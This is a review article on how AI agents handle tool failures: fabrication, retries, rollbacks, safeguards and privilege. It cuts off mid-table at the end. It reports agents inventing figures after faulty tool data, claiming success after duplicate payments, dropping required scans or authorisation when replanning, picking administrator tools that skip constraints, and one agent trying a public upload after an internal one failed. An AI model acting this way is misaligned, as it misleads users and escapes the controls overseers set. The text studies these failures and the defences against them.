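Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they could have made their mistakes separately. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and any one source is right 80% of the time. If three independent sources agree, they have about a 98% chance of being right, but if all three copied the same press release, the chance is still 80%.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, that had passed a check of the final answer. Of these, 33.2% cited several web pages that traced back to a single origin, and another 12.5% failed to acknowledge a conflict among the pages the assistant had retrieved. These figures come from one service, but they show that a correct answer can rest on much weaker evidence than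 its citations suggest.

The researchers scored each answer on a series of checks, stopping at the first failure. In order, they checked whether the main claim had a relevant citation, whether more than one source supported it, whether the sources had separate origins, and whether the answer acknowledged any conflict, attributed it to the right sources and resolved it sensibly. They then trained a small model to do this scoring and used its scores to train a search agent. The share of answers that passed every check up to and including acknowledging any conflict rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. Much of the improvement came from answers that had previously lacked a proper citation. In a third of the trained agent's answers, the sources still shared an origin. The scores measure how well the evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is true.

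Asking more agents doesn't add more sources either. O'Reilly's essay points out that five agents reading the same incomplete text will tend to make the same error. It also describes how attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted account recovery, which sent password-reset links to email addresses the attackers had supplied. A code sent to such an address would confirm only that the person asking controls it, whereas the address already on file is independent evidence of who owns the account.

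*DataRecycle* (2026), which extracts structured data from web pages, estimates how reliable each source is and checks whether sources agree. Using both makes sense, but the agreement check needs to count pages with the same origin as one source.

### What a record of sources adds

To count how many separate origins its evidence has, a system has to record where each piece came from. The fact-checking agent in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) stores each passage with its web address, a credibility rating and the time of extraction, so it can later exclude an unreliable site or refresh an old passage. Web addresses alone don't show that two newspapers printed the same press release, so the system would also have to compare the articles' wording or follow their citations.

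A record should also separate what influenced an action from what justified it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* gives the example of a false memory that causes an action without justifying it. In the shipping task, a log might show that the agent read an old note and then shipped the parcel. This doesn't establish that the note determined the address, or that the address was right.

The survey distinguishes three ways in which such records arise. The software that runs the agent can log directly that the agent opened a document. A person or model can judge afterwards whether the document supports the claim, but that judgement may be wrong. The weakest record is the agent's own citation, because a model can cite a passage it never used. Each record is also only as trustworthy as whoever stores it, and the survey found few reports of protection against later tampering.

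### Telling the user that the source has changed

*Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that human experts are expected to show why a source is reliable and to explain disagreements to their readers. It also argues that agents need a set way to handle missing or contradictory evidence. An agent that has changed source could meet the same standard as human experts with a short note that gives the new source, the reason for the switch, the age of the information and what remains unchecked: "The customer database was unavailable, so this address comes from a note saved on 3 August. Nobody has confirmed it since." If the sources disagreed, the note should give both versions and the reason for preferring one.

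An agent should include a note about a switch in sources only if the change could affect the user's decision. For example, the user doesn't need to know that the agent read a current backup of the same database. The harness should fill in the note's source and date from its own log, since the model's account of what it used is the least reliable record.

A note also has to arrive in time to be useful. If the agent tells the customer about the old address after posting the parcel, that only explains why it went missing. When an action is hard to undo, the agent should disclose the change when it asks for approval, or wait until the database is working again.

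## What do agents do when a tool fails?

An agent can report a tool failure, such as an unavailable customer database, only if it notices it. Some faults produce a clear error message, while others return what looks like a normal answer. The right response depends on what the agent sees and on how long the fault is likely to last.

### Matching the response to the fault

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used a language model to sort problem reports from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through MCP. Of the 13,824 faults whose type and duration the model identified, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or calls that never returned. About 91% were permanent, meaning they recurred until someone fixed the cause. Developers have little reason to report a fault that clears up by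 itself, so temporary faults are probably more common in practice than in these reports.

| What the agent sees | If the fault is probably temporary | If the fault will probably last |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | Wait, then retry ("too many requests") | Use another tool or source ("permission denied") |
| A timeout while reading | Retry once or twice | Use another tool |
| A timeout while changing something | Find out whether the change happened before repeating it | The same, and ask a person if no record settles it |
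| A malformed result | Retry once | Treat the data as unavailable |
| A plausible but wrong result | Compare it with a known total or a second source, then repeat the call | Discard it and use another source |

If no alternative works, the agent can give a partial answer, ask a person or stop. A sales summary that lacks one region is still useful if the agent names the missing region, but a partial answer doesn't help with a payment whose amount depends on the missing figure. If earlier steps have already damaged files or records, the agent also needs to restore them to an earlier state, which is called a rollback.

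A tool call may also fail because of an earlier mistake. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 types of failure across 12 parts of an agent system, from its goal to its tools. The design it proposes handles the failing step, decides how the task should continue and restores any damaged state. It also traces errors back to the plan. For example, if the plan relies on a file that doesn't exist, requesting the file again won't help, and the agent has to correct the plan. The design has been tested in only one case study, so nobody knows how often it would find the right cause.

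### How missing data becomes an invented answer

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces RetryRealistic, a test bed where agents work with real files and databases and a small local web server. It has 8 tools, 9 types of fault and 30 tasks. A fault occurs the first time an agent makes a particular call. Temporary faults clear on half of all retries, and lasting faults never clear. Every task has another route to the answer.

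The researchers ran each of four agents 525 times with faults and compared the final answers with the correct ones. They counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
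| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

In one task, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. This is a silent failure, because whoever receives that total has no reason to doubt it.

Agents that invented answers usually began doing so when they first accepted faulty data, rather than after many failed attempts. Kaynar and colleagues call this pattern silent ingestion. When a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers 7.0% of the time, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all.

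Those retry figures don't establish the cause, because some faults prompt more retries than others. A further experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers made the same call fail at the same point and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated information in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, about 20% with an empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

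Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Across the main test, fabrication ranged from 6.1% when a database was locked to 38.3% when data was incomplete. But neither factor predicts fabrication well, since the type of fault explained only about 6% of the variation and the model about 4%. The choice of model still matters in practice, because Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4.

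When a file was locked, the agents usually admitted failure. DeepSeek-V4 found the correct answer in 9.7% of these cases, and in 81.9% once the researchers let agents change the file's permissions. In an office, somebody may have locked the file on purpose, so a system should treat an agent's attempt to unlock it as a request for wider permissions, which needs approval.

### Adding a second model as a monitor

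Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a stronger model than any of the four agents. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction, such as an instruction to stop repeating a hopeless call. When the agent submits its final answer, the system runs several checks:

1. If the answer contains no value to check, the system asks the agent to restate it.
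2. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved.
3. For other values, code looks for the answer's main figures in the tools' output.
4. The monitor checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

If an answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version, which only asked the monitor whether an answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones because the monitor could not verify them.

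The monitor helped least with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs, no error appeared, so the monitor never intervened. The recalculation also passes an answer based on half the rows, since it matches the rows the agent received. Telling the agents never to invent values didn't help with this fault either. It would be better for the tool to return the total row count with the data, so that a deterministic gate could detect missing rows.

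### Are larger models more fault-tolerant?

Iannillo and colleagues placed a program between agents and their MCP tools. The program altered results, returned errors, delayed replies or left calls hanging, in roughly the proportions they had found in the problem reports. They tested two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks.

When tools failed, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 88% to 97% of runs, depending on the model and framework, so the failures mostly lowered the quality of their answers. Some runs scored high even though the agent never called the tool it was supposed to use. In one, the agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Such runs were almost as common without faults, so tool failures were not the main cause.

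The study's title claims that scale "does not purchase" fault tolerance, but the evidence supports only a narrower conclusion, that developers shouldn't assume a larger model will handle faults better without testing it. When tools failed, the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, but the uncertainty is wide enough that either model could have a modest advantage. The two models also scored about the same without faults, so these tasks were a poor test of whether greater ability helps. In RetryRealistic, the larger Llama model recovered more often and fabricated less than the smaller one, although it may simply be better at the tasks.

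Of the three frameworks, the one that makes a new plan each round usually switched to another tool after a failure, while LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK more often stopped calling tools and answered. LangChain lost the least quality, but its error handling may not be the reason, because its agents also encountered far fewer faults per run than those in the planning framework (2.3 vs. 8.6).

### Finding another route without asking the model

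*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) proposes that a Self-Healing Router, instead of the model, handle routine recovery from tool failures. The router represents tools as points in a graph and possible moves between them as edges, each with a weight. For example, to refund a customer, the agent looks up the order, sends the money through the payment company Stripe and confirms by email. Each of the four moves from start to finish has a weight of 1, for a total of 4. The backups, Razorpay for payments and SMS for messages, have a weight of 2 each.

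1. A monitor detects that Stripe and the email service are down.
2. The router sets the cost of every edge that touches them to infinity, which in effect removes those edges.
3. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a graph, returns the route through Razorpay and SMS, which costs 6.
4. The agent continues from its current position without repeating finished steps.

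The router calls the language model only when no path exists, such as when every payment service is down. The model can then choose a lesser goal or pass the case to a person.

Bholani compared the router with an agent whose model handles every decision and with a fixed workflow that has hand-written fallbacks:

| Approach | Scenarios handled correctly | Model calls | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
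| Self-Healing Router | 19 of 19 | 9 | 0 |
| Model decides every step | 19 of 19 | 123 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow | 16 of 19 | 0 | 3 |

In one of the silent failures, email and SMS were both down, and the workflow finished normally without notifying the customer about the refund. The router avoids this because it either finds a route or reports that none exists.

The test is convincing evidence that the router saves model calls on tasks with known substitutes, but it provides little evidence about reliability in real use. Bholani simulated the tools and the model, and every tool fault was an outage. The router would accept half a sales file as a success, just as the agents in RetryRealistic did. Someone also has to build the graph by hand and decide which tools can replace each other, including whether a substitute keeps the original's protections. It therefore makes sense to use the router for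 outages and leave unanticipated errors to the model.

### Three attempts can become 27

Retrying in one layer of a system adds only a few calls, but retrying in several layers multiplies them. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sets its software kit for the Kotlin programming language to try a failing call up to three times. Suppose the harness around an agent also tries each tool call three times, and the agent itself makes three attempts. If the service is down, the agent's three attempts become nine in the harness and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the service. If each call times out after ten seconds, the user waits at least four and a half minutes for a failure, and the service receives 27 times its normal load from this request.

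AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) recommends allowing no more than one retry in the lower layers and leaving the rest to the layer above. With no retries in the lower two layers, the same agent makes three calls. The guidance also advises waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay, so that many clients don't all retry at once.

### A request that succeeds but seems to fail

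Retrying can also repeat an action that already succeeded. Suppose an agent charges a customer $80 and the payment goes through, but the reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout, and if it sends the request again, the customer pays $160.

Before resending a payment request, a careful agent checks the list of charges and stops if it finds the payment. But if the agent checks after 35 seconds, finds nothing and sends a second request, the first can still go through at 90 seconds, and the payment may be made twice. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't rule out a double payment unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. The agent has to resend a lost request to finish the task, but until the charge appears, it can't tell a lost request from a slow one.

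An idempotency key lets an agent retry a payment request without charging the customer twice. The key is an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one action, so the first request and the retry might both carry "invoice-1047". The service makes the charge for whichever request arrives first and answers the other with the original result.

Li tested nine models with simulated services for payments, email and other work. These are the results for the six strongest:

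| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It timed out and succeeded later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Li caused the faults deliberately, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. In a further test with four models, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when a key was offered on every action that could cause one. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had sent its first request without a key, and a few because it made up a new key for the retry. Waiting for up to an hour before checking again was less reliable than using keys and far slower. When the software retried without telling the model, the share of tasks done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

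Agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so their final reports usually won't show the duplication. They did better when they had no way to check what had happened and asked a person, but the operator in Li's study was simulated and always knew the answer.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds a key for each action from the agent's identity, the action's type and content, and a time period. The harness should create the key once and store it, because rewording the message or retrying in the next time period would otherwise produce a different key.

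Idempotency keys don't prevent duplicates when an agent switches providers. The Self-Healing Router treats a timeout as a failure, so it could send a refund through Razorpay after Stripe had already paid it. Stripe and Razorpay keep separate records, and neither would recognise the other's key. Before switching, the router should check whether Stripe paid the refund, or ask a person if it can't.

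### Going back to a checkpoint

A rollback helps when an agent has damaged its own working files. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the harness saves a checkpoint of the conversation and the files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the conversation and files together, then adds the note.

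In one task, an agent had to repair some software and leave six deliberately damaged image files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the images. An agent that continued after the mistake couldn't recreate them exactly. Another restarted the task 26 times, losing its repairs each time, and never met all the requirements. AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

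AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% across 82 engineering tasks. Restoring the conversation but not the files gave only 43.9%, worse than not rewinding, probably because the conversation no longer matched the files. Without AgentRewind's notes, the success rate was 51.2%. After each failed submission, the agent received feedback on the first requirement it had missed. Most real tasks provide no such feedback, so an agent may not know when to rewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

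Restoring a checkpoint can repeat an action. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, reruns the steps after a restored checkpoint, including their tool calls. An email sent after the checkpoint could go out twice. *ACRFence* (2026) adds that agents issue tool calls that differ from the original ones after a restore, so software that looks for exact duplicates can miss the repeated action.

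### Incidents and actions that nobody can undo

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applies to AI agents the routine that security teams use after an incident. Suppose a coding agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. After that step, a rule written in plain language prompts the agent to check whether this has happened. The agent deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed and ends the task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans.

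In tests with GPT-5 acting as a coding agent, a household robot and a browser agent, AIR detected more than 90% of incidents. It had similar success at repairing the incidents it could repair and at preventing repeats. It raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, though the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for other reasons. The checks made safe tasks take about 40% longer. Because the agent judges its own actions, it may miss an incident if it misunderstands the situation.

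Xiao and colleagues marked repair as not applicable in 18 of the coding agent's 25 incident categories. AIR detected all 25 cases in which the agent had posted sensitive files online, but it couldn't make the files private again and could only write rules to block future attempts.

AgentRewind has the same limit. It restores files in the workspace but can't reverse network requests or calls to outside services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that very few systems can undo external effects such as payments. Some effects can be compensated for, but a refund doesn't erase the original charge, and Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

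In *Parallax* (2026), the system saves a copy of anything under its control before the agent overwrites or deletes it, and should require a person's approval before the agent takes an irreversible action outside that control. The order of the work also matters. An agent that has to calculate a bill, charge the customer and file a report should finish and check the calculation before it charges the customer, because a rollback can restore the report but not the customer's money.

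## Do safeguards survive when an agent takes another route?

When a tool fails, an agent may complete the task by another route that lacks one of the first route's protections. The report upload, for example, requires both a scan and an authorisation. Suppose the authorisation service approves the upload but the scanner is down. The agent finds a second upload tool that accepts files without a scan and uses it to send the report. The outside service confirms receipt and the agent reports success, but nobody has checked the report for customers' names.

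This is a post-fault downgrade, in which the agent loses a required protection when it replans after a failure. An agent that doesn't try to scan the report even though the scanner is working leaves the data just as exposed, but since no failure caused the omission, better recovery from failures won't prevent it.

A new route can be safe even if it differs from the old one. If a backup service fails before an agent edits a file, an ordinary copy protects the original just as well, provided the agent makes it before the edit. A copy made afterward saves only the edited version. Ma and colleagues therefore judged agents by what happened to the files, uploads and database queries, regardless of which tools the agents called or whether they reported success. A protected completion is a task finished with every required protection in place.

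### How often agents lose a protection

Ma and colleagues built 12 tasks of three kinds. Changing a file required a backup, uploading one required a scan and authorisation, and querying a database required a check of access rights. Seven models attempted each task three times with working tools, three times with random faults and three times with faults aimed at the protection services. Of these 756 runs, 747 ended normally.

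| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection lost after a failure | Protection missing for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working tools | 251 | 0 | 84 (33.5%) |
| Random faults | 247 | 9 (3.6%) | 83 (33.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 41 (16.5%) | 82 (32.9%) |

For the fault conditions, the last column shows all runs that lacked protection minus those downgraded after a fault. In every condition, about a third of runs lacked a protection, so the faults added to an existing problem. Targeted faults led to more downgrades than random ones, partly because agents encountered faults at different rates in the two conditions. Of the 50 downgraded runs, 39 still completed the task, so a test that scored only the final result would have counted them as successes.

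The effect of faults varied widely between models. Qwen Plus lacked protection 58.3 percentage points more often with targeted faults than with working tools. The rise was 27.8 points for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the other four models showed no clear rise. One of those four, GPT-4.1 mini, had no downgrades after a fault, but only because it so often worked without the protections from the start. It did so in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults, and it completed none of the 36 with the protections in place. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in all 36 of its runs.

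Only the two DeepSeek models in the study date from 2026. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini date from 2025, and GPT-4o mini and the two Qwen series (Plus and Max) from 2024. The study included no models from Anthropic or Google. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results show that a 2026 model can still drop protections after a failure, but the overall percentages are a poor guide to how other current models behave.

Under targeted faults, the downgrade rate was 22.2% for database tasks, 17.9% for uploads and 9.5% for file changes. The worst single task was uploading a bundle derived from other files, with downgrades in 6 of 21 runs. The differences between individual tasks are uncertain because each task had so few runs.

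### Agents that continue after a failed check

One explanation for the downgrades is that the agents misunderstood the error. Ma and colleagues tested this in a further 1,296 runs with four of the models. They varied how often the protection service failed, how it described the failure, and whether the agent could verify the description.

The wording of the service's report made little difference. Agents dropped a protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete check, and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown status. Some models dropped protections more often when the service could fail more times. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs with one possible failure, 16 with two, and 20 with three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. With three possible failures, it dropped a protection 11 times, always after the first failure.

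In some runs, the agent could also check a signed record of whether the protection was in place. When the status was unknown, DeepSeek Flash dropped protections in 6 of 36 runs without this record and in none with it, but GPT-4o mini still dropped them in more than a third of its runs with the record. In 68 runs, agents received authentic evidence that a protection was missing and still went ahead with the unprotected action.

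Every downgrade in this follow-up came after the model had received the failure message and responded to it. The agents therefore dropped the protection while making a new plan, rather than just finishing calls they had already issued. Of the 314 downgraded runs, 284 completed the task.

### ARGUS: obligations outside the plan

If an agent can ignore a warning, something outside the agent has to enforce the protection. ARGUS, the defence that Ma and colleagues propose, keeps the obligations in rules that the agent can't edit. In the upload task, it works as follows:

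1. The rules require a successful scan and a valid authorisation before any upload. ARGUS ties the evidence for both to the user, the file's location, a digital fingerprint of its contents and the destination. When the scanner fails, the authorisation still counts but the scan remains outstanding.
2. The agent proposes a new plan, such as using a second scanner and then uploading the report. ARGUS tries the plan on copies of the files and records, without sending anything. It rejects the plan if any step would take effect before its obligations were met.
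3. If the plan passes, ARGUS issues an identifier that the agent can use once. The identifier is tied to the state of the files and authorisation during the trial, so the agent needs a new trial if either changes.
4. Immediately before each real action, ARGUS checks the obligations again. It does the same for ordinary tool calls, so the agent can't avoid the scan by ignoring the approved plan or choosing another upload tool.

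If the agent edits the report after the scan, the fingerprint no longer matches and the report needs a new scan. A successful trial on copies can't replace that scan, because its results don't count as evidence about the real file. ARGUS limits the agent's database queries to the permitted rows and columns. Filtering the results afterwards would be too late, because the query would already have read the private data.

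The guarantee assumes that every tool that can take a sensitive action goes through ARGUS, that the code testing each obligation is correct, and that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action. If the agent can send files from a command line that ARGUS doesn't control, the upload gate won't stop those transfers. The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to transactions that several systems must complete together.

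### Blocking an action and finishing the task

In another 864 runs, Ma and colleagues compared three setups using four models. The first had no defence, the second blocked unprotected actions with a generic message, and the third blocked them in the same way but gave the agent trusted guidance on how to recover. All three offered the same tools, including safe substitutes. In half the runs, the first three calls to the main protection service failed.

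All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without a defence, and none occurred in the 576 runs with the gate. A gate that covers every sensitive action should prevent every loss by design, so this result is good evidence that the gate worked in this test environment. Developers could still overlook a route in a larger system.

Task completion was again a poor measure of safety in the runs without a defence. When the protection service failed, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks, but only 19 of them with the required protections. Qwen Plus completed 30 of the 36, but only 7 with those protections.

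Blocking alone often left the work unfinished. GPT-4o mini achieved protected completion in 9 of 35 runs when ARGUS only blocked it, and in 21 of 33 when ARGUS also helped it recover. For DeepSeek Flash, protected completions rose from 28 of 36 runs to 35 of 35. In one database task, the undefended agent ran its query after an incomplete access check, and the blocked agent stopped without an answer. With recovery help, the agent finished safely by using an equivalent check and a restricted view of the data.

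On the same tasks, recovery help raised DeepSeek Flash's protected completion by 22.2 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 36.1). GPT-4o mini gained 30.6 points, but its interval reached zero, so the true benefit could be negligible. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro already finished nearly everything when ARGUS only blocked it, without recovery help.

Testing plans on copies probably contributed little to these gains, because ARGUS accepted only 23 plans in the whole experiment and agents ran 21 of them. Most of the benefit must have come from the gate and the guidance.

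### Using more power than the task needs

An agent's new route can also use a more powerful tool than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returns a temporary error with a suggestion to try again. The agent instead calls an administrator's tool that skips the university's enrolment constraints. The result was correct because this student had met the prerequisites, but the same route would also have enrolled a student who had not.

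Yang and colleagues define over-privileged tool selection as choosing a more powerful tool before ruling out a less powerful one that could do the job. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, contains 544 simulated scenarios, each with three standard tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six can complete the task alone. The first call to each standard tool fails, but a second call to it succeeds.

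Six of the 11 models tested made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. It switched to a powerful tool after trying one standard tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically to use less powerful tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. However, this training used the same failure pattern as the benchmark, in which standard tools fail once and then work, so the improvement could be smaller when real tools fail in other ways.

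In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of failures by running the scenarios with and without them. Failures raised the rate of over-privileged choices by 48.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 57.5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without failures, both models used a powerful tool in less than 10% of scenarios. A third local model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no rise. The researchers ran the five larger, hosted models only with failures, so the size of the effect on those models is unknown.

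They then added a label to each tool's description, giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They compared this with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. As a control, they added labels giving only the tool's response time. The hosted model Qwen3.5-397B had the largest gain in safe completion, meaning that it finished the task without any powerful tool:

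| Information given to Qwen3.5-397B | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

In the first column, using a powerful tool counts as too early only if the agent hasn't yet tried all three standard ones. Privilege labels halved the rate of early use but barely improved safe completion, because they mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, the agent without labels tried one standard tool and then a powerful one. With labels, it tried each of the three standard tools once and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first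 standard tool, and the retry worked.

The combination wasn't best for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool but usually stopped after the standard tools failed. The instruction alone raised its safe completion rate from 11.9% to 30.0%, while the combination raised it to 20.0%. These percentages come from a single run of each setup.

In the main test, the costs on the labels perfectly separated the standard tools from the powerful ones in every scenario, which is unlikely in practice. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, the labels kept most of their effect on the two Qwen models tested. Labels can therefore work despite small mistakes, but a model could also follow a false label. For that reason, labels should come from a trusted source, and the system still needs a permission gate because an agent can ignore them.

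### A public site instead of an internal drive

Anthropic describes a similar case from its own use of Claude Code. When Claude Code couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The auto mode classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

In this case, the upload had failed, but no check had failed. The internal drive limited who could read the report, and the agent lost that protection when it changed the destination. A rule requiring only a scan before each upload could have allowed the public upload. Tying the authorisation to the destination, as ARGUS does, would stop it.

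Anthropic also reports that an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing records chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked that too, and Anthropic mentions no earlier failure. The company selected these incidents to illustrate the product's benefits and doesn't say how often agents attempt such actions.

### Soteria: checking the plan before the first step

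ARGUS checks a replacement plan after something has gone wrong. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) proposes verifying the agent's plan before it calls any tool, then using that plan to guide the agent if the system later blocks an action. A language model first translates the organisation's written policy into formal rules, which people check and correct.

Suppose a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The agent must confirm that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. In this simplified example, the airline also allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking.

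1. The model writes a plan as a small program. It looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the booking is recent enough.
2. A program verifier called Dafny examines every path through the plan. It checks that each tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path follows the policy. It rejects this plan because the agent could cancel without checking for completed flights.
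3. The model receives the reason and repairs the plan, with up to eight retries in the main tests. If verification still fails, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the remaining rules.
4. During the task, the agent sees the steps that remain. A separate monitor checks each proposed call against the rules. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing check, while the plan shows the agent how to continue.

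The agent can depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. For example, it can look up another reservation for the same customer. A stricter mode allows only the planned steps. Verifying the whole plan also covers steps required after an action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A check made only before the action can't ensure that those steps happen.

The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. It broke none of the formal rules, and on average its success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. They conclude that safety and task success "need not be traded off". But they count a task as successful only if the agent also follows every rule, which is similar to protected completion. Testing whether safety reduces the amount of work done requires a comparison of all completed tasks, including those in which the agent broke a rule:

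| Model | Airline: no guardrail | Airline: Soteria | Retail: no guardrail | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: no guardrail | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 60.0% | 27.2% | 35.1% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 62.0% | 37.7% | 45.6% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 70.0% | 38.6% | 56.1% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 88.0% | 53.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | 18.6% |

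The airline and retail results support the claim. The results for two of the models on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks involving files, documents and command lines, do not. Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guardrail and 8 with Soteria. Only 5 of the 13 followed every rule, so Soteria increased the number of tasks completed within the rules but reduced the total completed. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the rules, since some prevent serious damage and others only require the agent to list a folder before writing to it.

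Much of Opus 4.6's retail gain seems to come from completing requests rather than handing them off. Without a guardrail, it often gathered everything it needed for an exchange and then transferred the customer to a person, which it did in 23 tasks. Soteria's plan specified which change to make and when.

It is less clear how much verifying the plans contributes. On the airline tasks, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44% to 46%, a difference of one task, and left Gemini 3 Flash's at 32%. Building plans from reusable, already verified parts raised success to 50% for GPT-5.4-mini and 38% for Gemini 3 Flash, and adding the monitor raised it to 60% and 62%. He and colleagues didn't test the monitor without a verified plan, so the two effects are hard to separate. Still, as with ARGUS, blocking unsafe actions and showing the agent a way forward appear to matter more than approving its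 plan in advance.

Soteria's advantage over a simpler gate is also uncertain. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec's rules averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had only three planning retries in these runs. But AgentSpec allowed an average of 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria allowed none. In the main airline test with the same model, Soteria cost about four times as much per task as using no guardrail, because it wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

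The experiments didn't include deliberate tool failures, so they didn't test whether a verified plan would give an agent a safe route around a broken scanner. The finding of zero violations also depends on the rules being right, because the researchers measured violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces. They corrected and added rules while reviewing the results.

In one airline run, an agent without a guardrail upgraded a reservation to business class so that it could be cancelled, a workaround that He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit. The guardrail Soteria would have blocked the cancellation, but only until the agent checked for completed flights. Soteria's cancellation rules accept any business-class reservation, and its rules on changes don't appear to forbid the upgrade, so an agent that made the check could probably still use the workaround.

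## What happens when a request is moved to another model?

A system may change an agent in the middle of a task by replacing the model that runs it, even if the agent keeps the same plan, tools and permissions. Systems switch models for three main reasons, and each requires a different replacement.

| Reason | What the replacement needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
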